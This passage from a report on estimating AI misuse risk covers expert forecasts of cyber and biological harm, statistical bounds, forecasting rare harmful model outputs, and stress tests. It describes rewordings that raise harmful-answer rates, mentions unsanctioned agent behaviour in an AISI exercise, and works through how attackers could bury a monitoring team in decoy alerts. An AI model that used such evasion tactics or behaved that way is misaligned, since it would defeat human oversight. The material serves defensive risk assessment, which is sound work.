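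This problem may also have affected the seven scenarios in which losses rose, reducing the estimated rise without reversing it. "Seven of nine" is therefore best read as a count of the scenarios in which the rise was large enough to show despite the problem.

Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and this warning therefore applies more strongly to the eight scenarios without a human panel than to the ninth. They recommend using the results only for comparisons, such as deciding which step of an attack defenders should work on first.

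#### Using the results a year later

The October 2025 level corresponds to Claude Sonnet 4.5 solving 55% of Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent solving 12.5% of BountyBench. Agents that OpenAI was testing have since broken into a real company, so current models are almost certainly more capable than this level suggests.

Current models have not necessarily reached the saturated level. The level depends on particular tasks, and a model with a high overall score may have solved some of them only after many tries. The developer of the cyber model should test it on the selected tasks and find which ones it solves nine times in ten. A model that solves the hardest Cybench task but not the hardest BountyBench task is between the two levels. If it solves both, the developer can use the saturated estimates only as a minimum, because the experts didn't consider anything more capable.

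#### Adding the safeguards back

The study assumes that attackers have full use of the model. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets such access, which the developer needs to compare its release options. This factor should apply only to the increase in losses, not to the whole loss. If staged release leaves 5% of attackers with access, the increase is 5% of $132.8 million, or $6.64 million on top of the $40 million baseline. Multiplying the whole $172.8 million loss by 5% would give $8.64 million, which is below the baseline because it leaves out losses from the 95% of attackers who carry on without the model.

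The study also holds defences fixed, assuming that attackers adopt AI faster than defenders do. This is reasonable for a first estimate of the danger, but it leaves out any benefit from staged release, which is meant to give defenders a head start.

### Forecasts of biological risk

In biology, some researchers have asked experts for the final probability directly, without estimating each step. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments.

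That is an increase in expected deaths from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500. The ratio of five is close to the 4.32 in the ransomware example, but the two come from very different kinds of evidence. An expert who says 1.5% has combined the number of attackers, their skill and the spread of the disease in one judgement, so if another expert says 0.1%, nobody can tell which of these they disagree about. But asking a single question avoids the errors that come from multiplying many separate guesses, and it covers routes that a step-by-step model would omit.

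In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research institute GovAI, Righetti (2025) takes a position between the two. He uses a simple model, historical cases, expert estimates and comparisons with similar events to convert a test result into a change in risk. His main assumption is that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. He then estimates how this would change the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by one person acting alone.

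This conversion depends heavily on the baseline. If 1% of such people already have the skill, an increase of 10 percentage points multiplies the number of capable people by eleven. If 30% have it, the same increase raises the number by a third. A trial that reports only the difference between two groups therefore omits the baseline that the calculation needs. The baseline is also hard to measure. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) pointed to uncertain biological data, results that vary between environments, and laboratory skills that people learn by doing and cannot write down.

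### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues report what they describe as the largest public randomised trial of how language models affect novices' work in biology. The 153 participants attempted harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for parts of a dangerous project. The researchers registered their plan in advance and fixed the statistical analysis before they knew who was in which group, so they could not choose the most striking comparison afterwards.

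Of the participants with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core task. In the control group, 6.6% did.

If the groups were about the same size, these percentages mean that four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, chance could easily hide a real effect. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it.

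The result does show, however, that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, which many people had expected from models that beat experts on written tests. Even the 10-point improvement in Righetti's calculation lies outside the range. His assumption concerns a different task and people with a science education, so the trial doesn't refute it, but it does suggest that nobody should infer such an improvement from a benchmark.

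A study of novices provides much less evidence about skilled attackers, who fail for different reasons, or about groups with more time and money. It provides almost no evidence about later models, so relying on an old null result is dangerous. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a RAND study in which 45 participants planned an imaginary attack, and those with a language model and the internet did not score significantly higher than those with the internet alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) later found that models could bring people with little training up to expert level or beyond on biology tasks done at a computer. The two studies used different tasks, but a developer that had treated the first result as settled would have been badly out of date by the second.

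The two trials of 2026 are easier to interpret together. Help with knowledge raises the chance of completing some steps, but the manual steps stay hard. If planning succeeds half the time and the laboratory work 6% of the time, perfect advice on planning raises the chance of overall success from 3% to 6%. Any further increase has to come from better laboratory work, which only a laboratory trial can measure.

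### Scoring the experts

The forecasts and the risk models all depend on experts whose track records nobody has checked. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a way to check them. Alongside the real questions, analysts ask the experts some questions whose answers only the analysts know. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 such questions, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true answer. If only ten do, the expert is overconfident, since someone with accurate ranges would do that badly less than once in 100,000 attempts. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts whose ranges are both accurate and narrow, and can give the rest no weight.

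Murray and colleagues offered their experts simple calibration exercises but gave everyone's estimates equal weight. One argument for this is that, with only nine experts, weighting them by performance could let two or three determine the result. The better objection to Cooke's method is that the test questions must resemble the real ones. A developer can ask how many ransomware victims a police database recorded last quarter, but an expert who knows the answer within 10% may still have no idea how criminals would use a new AI model.

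Where researchers have compared experts' forecasts of AI with events, the experts have consistently underestimated progress. Most participants in the biorisk survey thought that AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. By the winter of 2025–26, according to NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all outperforming experts on the test. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute again found that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

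One condition the experts attached to the 1.5% figure has come true, but this doesn't show that the risk is already 1.5%, because the figure assumed several capabilities. AI passing the test years early may mean that AI is more dangerous than the experts thought, or that the test was easier to pass than they thought and is a weaker sign of danger. The trial with novices gives some support to the second explanation. The experts would have to answer the question again, knowing what they know now.

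The error shows that knowing about pandemics doesn't make a person good at predicting AI. This makes the conditional questions in the SaferAI study sensible, since they ask a cybersecurity expert only about attackers and leave the AI's capability to be measured.

The novice trial may also be useful for scoring forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* explains that Active Site, the organisation running the trial, arranged for 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. They also stated in advance how each possible result would change their estimate of biological risk. This exercise is about as close as anyone has come to a test question on uplift itself, and it makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions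 for cyber trials in the same way.

Forecasting scores also need careful interpretation. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) concludes that experts were far more accurate than language models, with a score of 0.0225 against 0.1352 for o3. But 0.0225 is the experts' median over 157 questions, and their mean was 0.1573. If o3's score is a mean, comparing means slightly favours o3, which matters to anyone using the paper to choose between a human panel and a simulated one.

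### False precision

Critics object that multiplying guesses produces a figure such as $172.8 million, which looks precise but rests on opinion. Rounding the figure and giving a range easily fixes the false precision. The more serious worry is that people will use the number without its warning. An executive who hears "$170 million, but very uncertain" may remember only the $170 million, and the next team may base its own work on that figure.

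One alternative is to use words or broad bands. Touzet and colleagues point to Britain's National Risk Register, which places threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. Bands reflect how little anyone knows about the level of a risk, but they can hide a change in it, which is what matters for a release decision. If a band runs from $100 million to $1 billion, AI could raise losses from $110 million to $475 million without moving the threat to a new square on the grid.

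Verbal risk estimates are also almost impossible to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues argue that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures barely move, someone has to review the model, whereas a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage is consistent with almost any outcome. In practice, even the numerical prediction will be hard to test, because attackers' tools and the damage they do change at the same time. Murray and colleagues also argue that experts can use numbers to find where they disagree. Two specialists may both call the ransomware risk high. If one estimates that AI will multiply the number of attackers by 1.5 and the other by 3, and they agree on everything else, they disagree about recruitment among criminals, which people who monitor criminal forums can investigate.

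This reply is right that numbers help organise an argument. Members of the SaferAI panel, for example, disagreed most about quantities, so more evidence would help most there. But using numbers doesn't make the total reliable, and a group can settle on a figure simply because somebody wrote it down first.

The developer needs only as much precision as its decision requires, which for the cyber model is little. The data on past attacks showed that wide release meets the $5 million limit only if AI multiplies losses by less than about 1.6, or by less than 3.5 at the very bottom of the range. The developer can therefore ask its panel a simpler question than SaferAI did: whether the multiplier for this model, behind its filters, is above 3.5, below 1.6 or somewhere between. If nearly all the experts put it above 3.5, the decision is the same whether they say 4 or 40. If their answers straddle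 1.6, the developer cannot decide from the estimate and should keep to its starting position of staged release.

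## What tail risks and sparse data allow one to conclude

Criminals attack small firms with ransomware every week, so the developer could compare its options with a rough multiplier. The blackout scenario, in which two skilled groups attack power suppliers, is much harder to assess. An attack succeeds about once in 67 years and costs $2 billion, and nobody has a record long enough to check such a rate. Analysts call the risk from rare outcomes with very large losses tail risk, after the thin end of a probability distribution. The available data can establish little about it.

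### What a clean record supports

Suppose testers try 300 times to get ransomware code past the cyber model's filters, and the filters stop every attempt. The true failure rate could still be 1%, because at that rate the chance of 300 clean tests in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians use that 5% to define a 95% upper bound. For n independent tests without a failure, the bound is the rate p that solves

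(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which comes to about 3 ÷ n. A bound of one in a million therefore takes 3 million clean tests. If people send a million such requests a day, a 1% failure rate lets 10,000 through, and even a rate of one in a million lets one through on an average day.

Yearly records provide fewer observations than tests do. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 74% chance that 30 years will pass without one. Thirty years without a catastrophe put the 95% upper confidence bound on the yearly probability at about 9.5%, which only just rules out a rate of one catastrophe per decade.

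When a 30-year record contains no catastrophes, any single estimate of the annual probability depends on an assumption the analyst adds. The plain average is zero. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary catastrophe and one imaginary quiet year, which gives 1 in 32, or 3.1%. Another standard formula adds half of each and gives 1.6%.

The calculation also treats the years as interchangeable, but most past attacks on power grids came from people without capable AI. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for inferring future risks only from past experience. In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If only one past year resembles the next, a record with no events gives an upper bound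 of 95%.

### Ten attempts at a practice network

Capability tests produce small samples too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model.

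An increase from 3 successes in 10 runs at one checkpoint to 6 in 10 at a later one is weak evidence that the success rate rose. The exact 95% interval for 3 in 10 runs from about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 7%, three or more successes would occur about 2.5% of the time, and at 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. The interval for 6 in 10 runs from 26% to 88%, so the two overlap widely. If the checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 37% of such comparisons.

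AISI had other reasons to think the newer checkpoint was better. The checkpoint finished a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before. Counting completed steps also gives more information per attempt than counting only complete attacks. The April version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model.

Small differences between companies' models are even less informative. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's May post reported 3 of 10. That one extra success moves the confidence interval from 3–56% to 7–65%, so a difference this small can't support a ranking of models.

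To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%, a tester needs about 40 attempts with each version. On AISI's newest network, Zero Energy, the median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 40 attempts would cost roughly $7,000, which a developer can afford when a release decision is worth millions.

The conditions of the Zero Energy test limit what can be concluded from it more than the small number of attempts does. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would. That result gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 100% for the success rate, but only under the conditions tested: AISI had disabled the model's safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a misconfigured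 router gave the model a better starting position than intended. If the model succeeded in 1,200 out of 1,200 attempts under the same conditions, the interval would begin at 99.7%, but the developer would still not know how the model performs against a network with a security team.

Repeating the same tasks has a similar limit. AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks contains only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. If the six are a fair sample of long tasks, the model could fail up to 39% of such tasks. Running each of the six another hundred times would not change that figure.

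### When a few events carry most of the loss

So far, every attempt has either succeeded or failed. Losses also differ in size, and with heavy-tailed losses, the largest events are so much larger than the rest that they dominate the total. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and the exponent α sets how quickly large losses become rare. A lower α means a heavier tail. The mean loss is m × α ÷ (α − 1), provided α is above 1. The table uses m = $100,000.

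| Exponent | Median loss | Mean loss | Where the worst 1% begins | Share of expected loss from the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $126,000 | $150,000 | $0.5 million | 5% |
| 1.5 | $159,000 | $300,000 | $2.2 million | 22% |
| 1.1 | $188,000 | $1.1 million | $6.6 million | 66% |

In the last two rows, the mean is 3 times the minimum loss in one and 11 times in the other. Their medians differ by less than a fifth, so an analyst who looked only at typical attacks could hardly tell the two rows apart.

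Sample averages mislead for the same reason. Suppose the exponent is 1.1 and the developer has records of 50 attacks. There is a 61% chance that none of the 50 belongs to the worst 1%. If none does, the average recorded loss will be about $380,000, roughly a third of the true mean. With no outliers in the records, the developer will see no sign that this average is too low. If a later attack costs $50 million, the average will rise to well over $1 million, and people may conclude that attacks have become more damaging even though the distribution of losses is the same.

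Estimating a power law's exponent from sparse data leaves the average loss very uncertain. With 50 losses and an estimate of 1.3, the 95% interval for the exponent runs from about 0.94 to 1.66. At 1.66, the mean is 2.5 times the minimum loss, but at 1 or below, the formula gives an infinite mean. Real losses have a ceiling, and including one makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on the ceiling the analyst chooses. With an exponent of 1 and a minimum loss of $100,000, raising the ceiling from $1 billion to $1 trillion raises the mean from about $920,000 to $1.6 million, and analysts can't determine the right ceiling from past attacks.

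The developer's figure of $200,000 per ransomware attack could have this fault. Uneven reporting pushes the recorded average up, but a short record will probably miss the very worst attacks, which pushes it down. The developer should at least recalculate its results with a hypothetical $100 million attack added to the data. If that changes the preferred option, the decision depends on rare, very large losses, and the recorded average is not enough to decide it.

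### Steps that succeed or fail together

Sparse data also make it hard to tell whether events are connected. Suppose a blackout requires ten steps and attackers succeed at each one 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, all ten succeed 11% of the time. If a single factor decides every step, such as whether the attackers have an administrator's password, the steps succeed or fail together, and all ten succeed 80% of the time.

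If attackers differ in skill, the overall success rate falls in between. Suppose half of them succeed at each step 95% of the time and the other half 65%. The average for each step is still 80%, but 31% of attacks succeed at all ten. A developer that tests the steps separately will measure 80% for each and can't tell whether the overall rate is 11%, 31% or 80%. SaferAI's conditional questions about each step avoid this problem.

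Adding safeguards helps much less when a single cause can disable them all. Three independent safeguards that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in 1,000. If a stolen staff login, for example, also disables all three in 1% of attacks, they will together miss about 1.1% of attacks, eleven times as many. A fourth safeguard that depends on the same login would barely reduce that rate.

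Errors in estimates can also be correlated. In the earlier ransomware example, independent errors in the four factors gave a 90% range of $77 million to $389 million. But somebody who overrates AI will probably overrate all four factors. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of every pair, the range widens to $48 million to $623 million. Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time, as SaferAI's researchers do, accounts for the correlation that comes from disagreement between experts, but not for mistakes that all the experts share.

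Dependence can also work in the developer's favour. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case on cyber misuse. That part has seven components, all of which must hold, and 95% confidence in all seven together required 99.3% confidence in each. If the doubts about the components overlap, overall confidence is higher. Even if they don't overlap at all, seven doubts of 0.7% add up to only 4.9%.

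Reaching 99.3% confidence in each component is difficult. Even 95% is ambitious for a claim about what attackers will do, and it gives an overall confidence of 70% if the doubts are independent and could give as little as 65% if they are not. Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim might justify more confidence than a single chain.

### Forecasting a model's rare outputs

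Statistics are more useful for studying rare model outputs than rare catastrophes, because a developer can rerun a model as often as its budget allows. Engineers use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from less than a century of records. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied the theory to language models.

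They start from the fact that a model does not always give the same answer to the same query. Each query therefore has an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour on a given try. The method works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
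4. Extend the line to queries too rare to appear in the test set.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Under the straight-line assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by two-thirds. The worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could therefore forecast a serious problem using a test in which no answer was harmful.

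Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time.

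The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these errors were in tiny probabilities, so they were small in absolute terms, but they would matter to a developer planning for billions of queries. The experiments mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence because this took little compute, but a smaller experiment that counted useful answers more broadly also gave accurate forecasts.

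The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, that the ten worst test queries already lie in the tail, and that the tail keeps its shape. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model.

#### Measuring the probabilities more cheaply

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of samples needed for the first step. An output with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 95% chance of not appearing in 500 ordinary samples. They used importance sampling, which here means sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference between the two versions. If 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each was 2,000 times more likely from that version than from the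 original, each counts as 1/2,000 of an answer. The estimate for the original is then 0.05 harmful answers in 500, or one in 10,000.

Their results show how misleading a single sample can be. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was asked once. When each was asked 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. An innocent-looking rewording of one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes also raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19% for Microsoft's Phi-4 model.

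Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case for unseen queries accurately, but they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so nearly every request had rewordings on both sides of the split. That made the test easier than forecasting for a new user, who may ask about something that none of the 309 requests covered. The method also needs the model's weights and a second language model to judge which answers are harmful, and the researchers tried it only on small models answering single questions.

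*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that outsiders without the model's weights can use to estimate how often rare bad behaviour occurs. At each stage, the method keeps the prompts that produce the worst behaviour and generates variations that are at least as bad. If each of three stages keeps the worst tenth and a fifth of the final prompts reach the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%.

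The prompts come from an artificial procedure, though, and real users may write nothing like them. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. They have tested only for excessively long and repetitive answers.

### Why rare harms are different

These methods can improve the estimate of one factor in the risk model, the chance that an attacker gets a useful answer, because a developer can ask a model the same question 10,000 times. They cannot estimate how often blackouts will follow, because a year's events cannot be repeated. Extreme value methods need a set of comparable events that includes a few large ones, and no such set exists for blackouts caused by criminals using AI.

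Attackers also don't draw their queries at random. If a query works once in 10,000 tries, someone who can repeat it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of at least one success, and someone who finds a better wording may need only a few tries. For either attacker, the average failure rate over all users is nearly irrelevant. This is another reason to limit how often one account can try. Staged release makes the limit easier to enforce because a vetted customer can't simply open another account.

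Wide release also changes the conditions under which earlier data were collected. A record from a period of restricted access reflects a time when few attackers had the model, so it is less useful for estimating misuse after wide release. Engineers worry that a changing climate makes old flood records less useful in the same way, but a developer causes the change itself and can do so within hours.

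### Bounds and near misses

When the data cannot support an estimate, a bound may still help. Suppose the developer gives the cyber model to 200 vetted organisations for four months and finds no misuse. The upper bound on misuse is about 1.5% of customers if the monitoring team would catch every case, and 3% if it would catch only half. At the higher bound, opening access to 20,000 similar customers could mean up to 600 misused accounts. Neither bound applies to unvetted members of the public.

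An upper bound describes how much risk the record leaves open. Critics can fairly object that short records always produce alarming bounds, such as a 9.5% yearly chance of catastrophe, and that a regulator that treated every upper bound as a best estimate would never approve a new technology. Evidence from outside the record can rule out some of the risk. For example, showing that a power station's safety equipment has no connection to any network is good evidence against certain attacks, even though it adds no years to the record. The developer can also compare how its options perform across scenarios without estimating the tail.

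Near misses, events that would have caused harm if one more thing had gone wrong, offer more data than disasters do. Suppose power suppliers record 20 break-ins a year in which attackers reach the control systems but cause no blackout. If 1% of such break-ins led to a blackout, one would happen about every five years, and if 0.1% did, about every 50 years. The count of near misses is solid, but the estimate still depends on a guess about how often they would turn into disasters.

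A near miss is also more useful when the number of chances for it to happen is known. AISI found unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents in an exercise where seven models attacked two practice networks over a total of 122 runs. Even if only one run had included such behaviour, the 95% interval for the rate would be 0.02% to 4.5%. That excludes a rate of zero, which no number of clean runs could do. But the runs come from seven models, so the average rate may not be accurate for any one of them.

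A developer that encourages staff to report near misses will record more of them than one that punishes the people involved, and may therefore look more dangerous. Developers should use near misses mainly to find out which safeguards failed, and be cautious about treating a change in the number reported as a change in risk.

### Banks' models of operational risk

Banks have already tried to estimate rare losses from short records. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events, and includes fraud and cyberattacks. In 2004, the Basel Committee's Basel II rules allowed banks, with their supervisors' approval, to use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against this risk. The capital had to cover the annual loss that a bank would expect to exceed only once in 1,000 years. The rules required just five years of the bank's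 own loss data, or three when it first adopted the method.

A bank would need about 3,000 years without a loss above some amount to show from its own record that such a loss occurs less than once in 1,000 years. The rules therefore also called for data from other banks, scenario analysis and an assessment of the bank's controls. The estimate still depended heavily on the modeller's judgement. In the Pareto example, if a bank has one loss a year, the once-in-1,000-years loss is 100 times the minimum loss at an exponent of 1.5 and 533 times at 1.1. Two banks with similar records could therefore hold very different amounts of capital, and each had a financial reason to prefer the lower figure.

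The Basel Committee proposed abandoning these models in March 2016 and confirmed the decision in December 2017 in *Basel III: Finalising post-crisis reforms*. In a summary of the reforms, it explained that some banks had held too little capital to cover their operational losses, and that losses from misconduct and weak controls had shown how hard such risks were to model. It had earlier complained that banks were hard to compare because their methods varied so much.

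The replacement is a single formula that takes 12% to 18% of a measure of the bank's size, based on its income and expenses, and adjusts the result for average losses over ten years. National supervisors may switch off the adjustment. The formula is crude, since a bank that improves its controls today may see little benefit for years, but two banks with the same accounts get the same capital requirement. The Committee stopped banks from using their own models to set this requirement, though they can still use models to manage the risk.

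The precedent is relevant to frontier AI because the EU's code of practice asks developers to model their own risks. If a regulator made release depend on a developer's estimate of a once-in-1,000-years loss, the developer could assume a tail that favoured release, and nobody could prove it wrong. The regulator would do better to set some of the assumptions itself, such as the tail exponent and the size of the worst attack.

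### The Reactor Safety Study

In October 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, which a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen had prepared. The study used event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened. It put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an upper limit of about one in 3,300. Its executive summary estimated that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, about as often as a meteorite would.

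The Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In their 1978 report, NUREG/CR-0400, they concluded that they could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. They criticised its data, its statistics and its treatment of failures with a common cause. They also found that the executive summary described the study poorly and made the study too easy to use as reassurance about reactors.

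A common cause can disable several safety systems at once. This happened to one reactor at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, when a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to electrical cables. For linked failures, the Reactor Safety Study often used the logarithmic midpoint between complete independence and complete dependence. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 times, they fail together once in a million times if independent and once in 1,000 if fully dependent. The midpoint, about one in 32,000, is a compromise between these two assumptions and is not supported by any observation of pumps.

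In January 1979, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American commercial reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years by then. One meltdown in, say, 400 reactor-years gives a 95% interval of one in 16,000 to one in 72 per reactor-year. That interval excludes the study's central estimate but not its upper limit, so the accident was not enough to determine how wrong the study had been.

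The Three Mile Island accident did support another of the study's findings, that small leaks, routine disturbances and operator errors contributed much of the risk. Regulators had concentrated instead on the sudden break of a large pipe. The Lewis group had praised the study's method and complained that the Commission's priorities did not reflect its findings. In the accident, a valve stuck open after a routine disturbance, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water.

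The Commission then expanded its use of the method. In its 1995 policy statement, it called for more probabilistic analysis to complement fixed engineering requirements and multiple layers of protection. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they compared, including aviation and finance, similarly combined probabilities with fixed requirements.

For the blackout scenario, the developer can use its risk model in the same way to calculate whether a second login check or a limit on repeated attempts blocks more of the routes to a blackout. This comparison is possible because much of the uncertainty about how often anyone attacks power suppliers affects both results equally. Whatever the estimated frequency, the developer should also require some protections, such as a way to shut off a misused account without relying on the login system, which the attacker may have compromised.

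## Running stress tests for sudden shocks and slow-moving risks

The loss estimate for staged release was based on the assumption that vetting and monitoring would keep out 95% of attackers. That figure depends on how a small team performs when things go wrong, which a stress test can partly measure. The developer has already decided that a week of undetected misuse would be enough reason to hold back the cyber model.

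### The procedure

The same steps work for a bank and for a monitoring team:

1. Choose what to stress and how to measure the result.
2. Set the severity.
3. Specify how each variable changes during the scenario.
4. Fix what the participants may assume.
5. Collect their responses.
6. Work out how those responses affect one another.
7. Change the scenario to match and repeat.

A stress test can easily use a measure that suits the participants better than the people they serve. In 2024, the Bank of England asked financial firms to model an attack on settlement, the stage at which money and securities change hands. Under the Bank's limit for such disruption, firms should be able to complete payments by the end of the day they are due, and should have tested plans for when they can't. The Bank found that participants were good at modelling the scenario and restoring their own systems, but that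 most did not properly understand this limit or how disruption could destabilise the financial system. An AI developer that measures only the hours until detection could make a similar mistake. If attackers can get everything they need from the model in one hour, detecting them after two hours is a failure, so testers should also record what the attackers obtained.

Stress tests work best when severity increases in steps, because a single severe scenario shows whether the organisation fails but not the level of severity at which it starts to fail. The Bank's 2024 test moved from a suspected attack to a confirmed attack and then to a longer one, according to A&O Shearman's *PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025). The developer could start with one misused account, increase the number to a dozen, and then add a week of login system failures.

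The scenario then needs a timetable. If the description is only "attackers misuse several accounts", one participant will imagine an attack lasting an afternoon and another an attack lasting a month, and nobody can compare their answers. A usable timetable includes how many accounts the attackers control each day, how many requests they send and when the first customer complains.

Participants also tend to assume that help will arrive. British regulators published draft guidance in November 2026 that would rule out one such assumption. According to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* (2026), the regulators expect firms to be able to rebuild critical systems without backups that an attacker may have compromised. In the developer's test, the monitoring team should not be able to borrow engineers from other departments until the third day. The team also should not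 know when the test begins, since people who expect an attack find it sooner.

### When the responses collide

Plans that would each work alone can fail when many firms use them at once. Suppose ransomware hits 60 small firms on the same morning, and all of them plan to call the same recovery company, which has 15 teams that each take four days to restore a firm's systems. The company can restore only 15 firms every four days, so the last firms wait 16 days and the average wait is ten, although every firm honestly reported that recovery would take four. In the next round of the test, some of the 45 firms that face more than a week without their files will pay the ransom, and the criminals can spend the money on further attacks.

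The developer's monitoring team can run into the same problem. Suppose it can review 100 alerts a day and ordinary use produces 80, so it reviews every alert within a day. Attackers with several stolen accounts first send odd but harmless requests, which trigger another 120 alerts a day. The backlog grows by 100 a day and reaches 700 after a week. If the team reviews alerts in order, an alert about real misuse on the eighth day waits seven days. The developer's condition for holding the model back is now met, even though the same team might catch a lone attacker within hours.

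The team will probably respond by raising the threshold for an alert. If that halves the number of alerts, the backlog stops growing, but attackers who learn of the change can stay just below the new threshold. Reviewing the most serious alerts first is better, provided the attackers can't make their decoys look serious. The testers should run the scenario again after each change, because a single round would miss how the team and the attackers adapt to each other.

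### Starting from the failure

In a reverse stress test, analysts start with a failure and work out what would have to happen to cause it. British regulators required banks to run such tests after the 2008 crisis, partly because managers tend to choose scenarios they expect to survive.

For the monitoring team, the failure is a seven-day wait, which takes a backlog of 700 alerts. The team has 20 reviews a day to spare, so the attackers succeed if

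(extra alerts per day − 20) × days ≥ 700

Attackers could trigger 370 extra alerts a day for two days, 120 a day for a week or 55 a day for 20 days. The slowest version is the most worrying because, unlike a sudden surge, it might not attract attention. If each account can trigger five alerts a day before the system locks it, the slow version takes only 11 stolen accounts.

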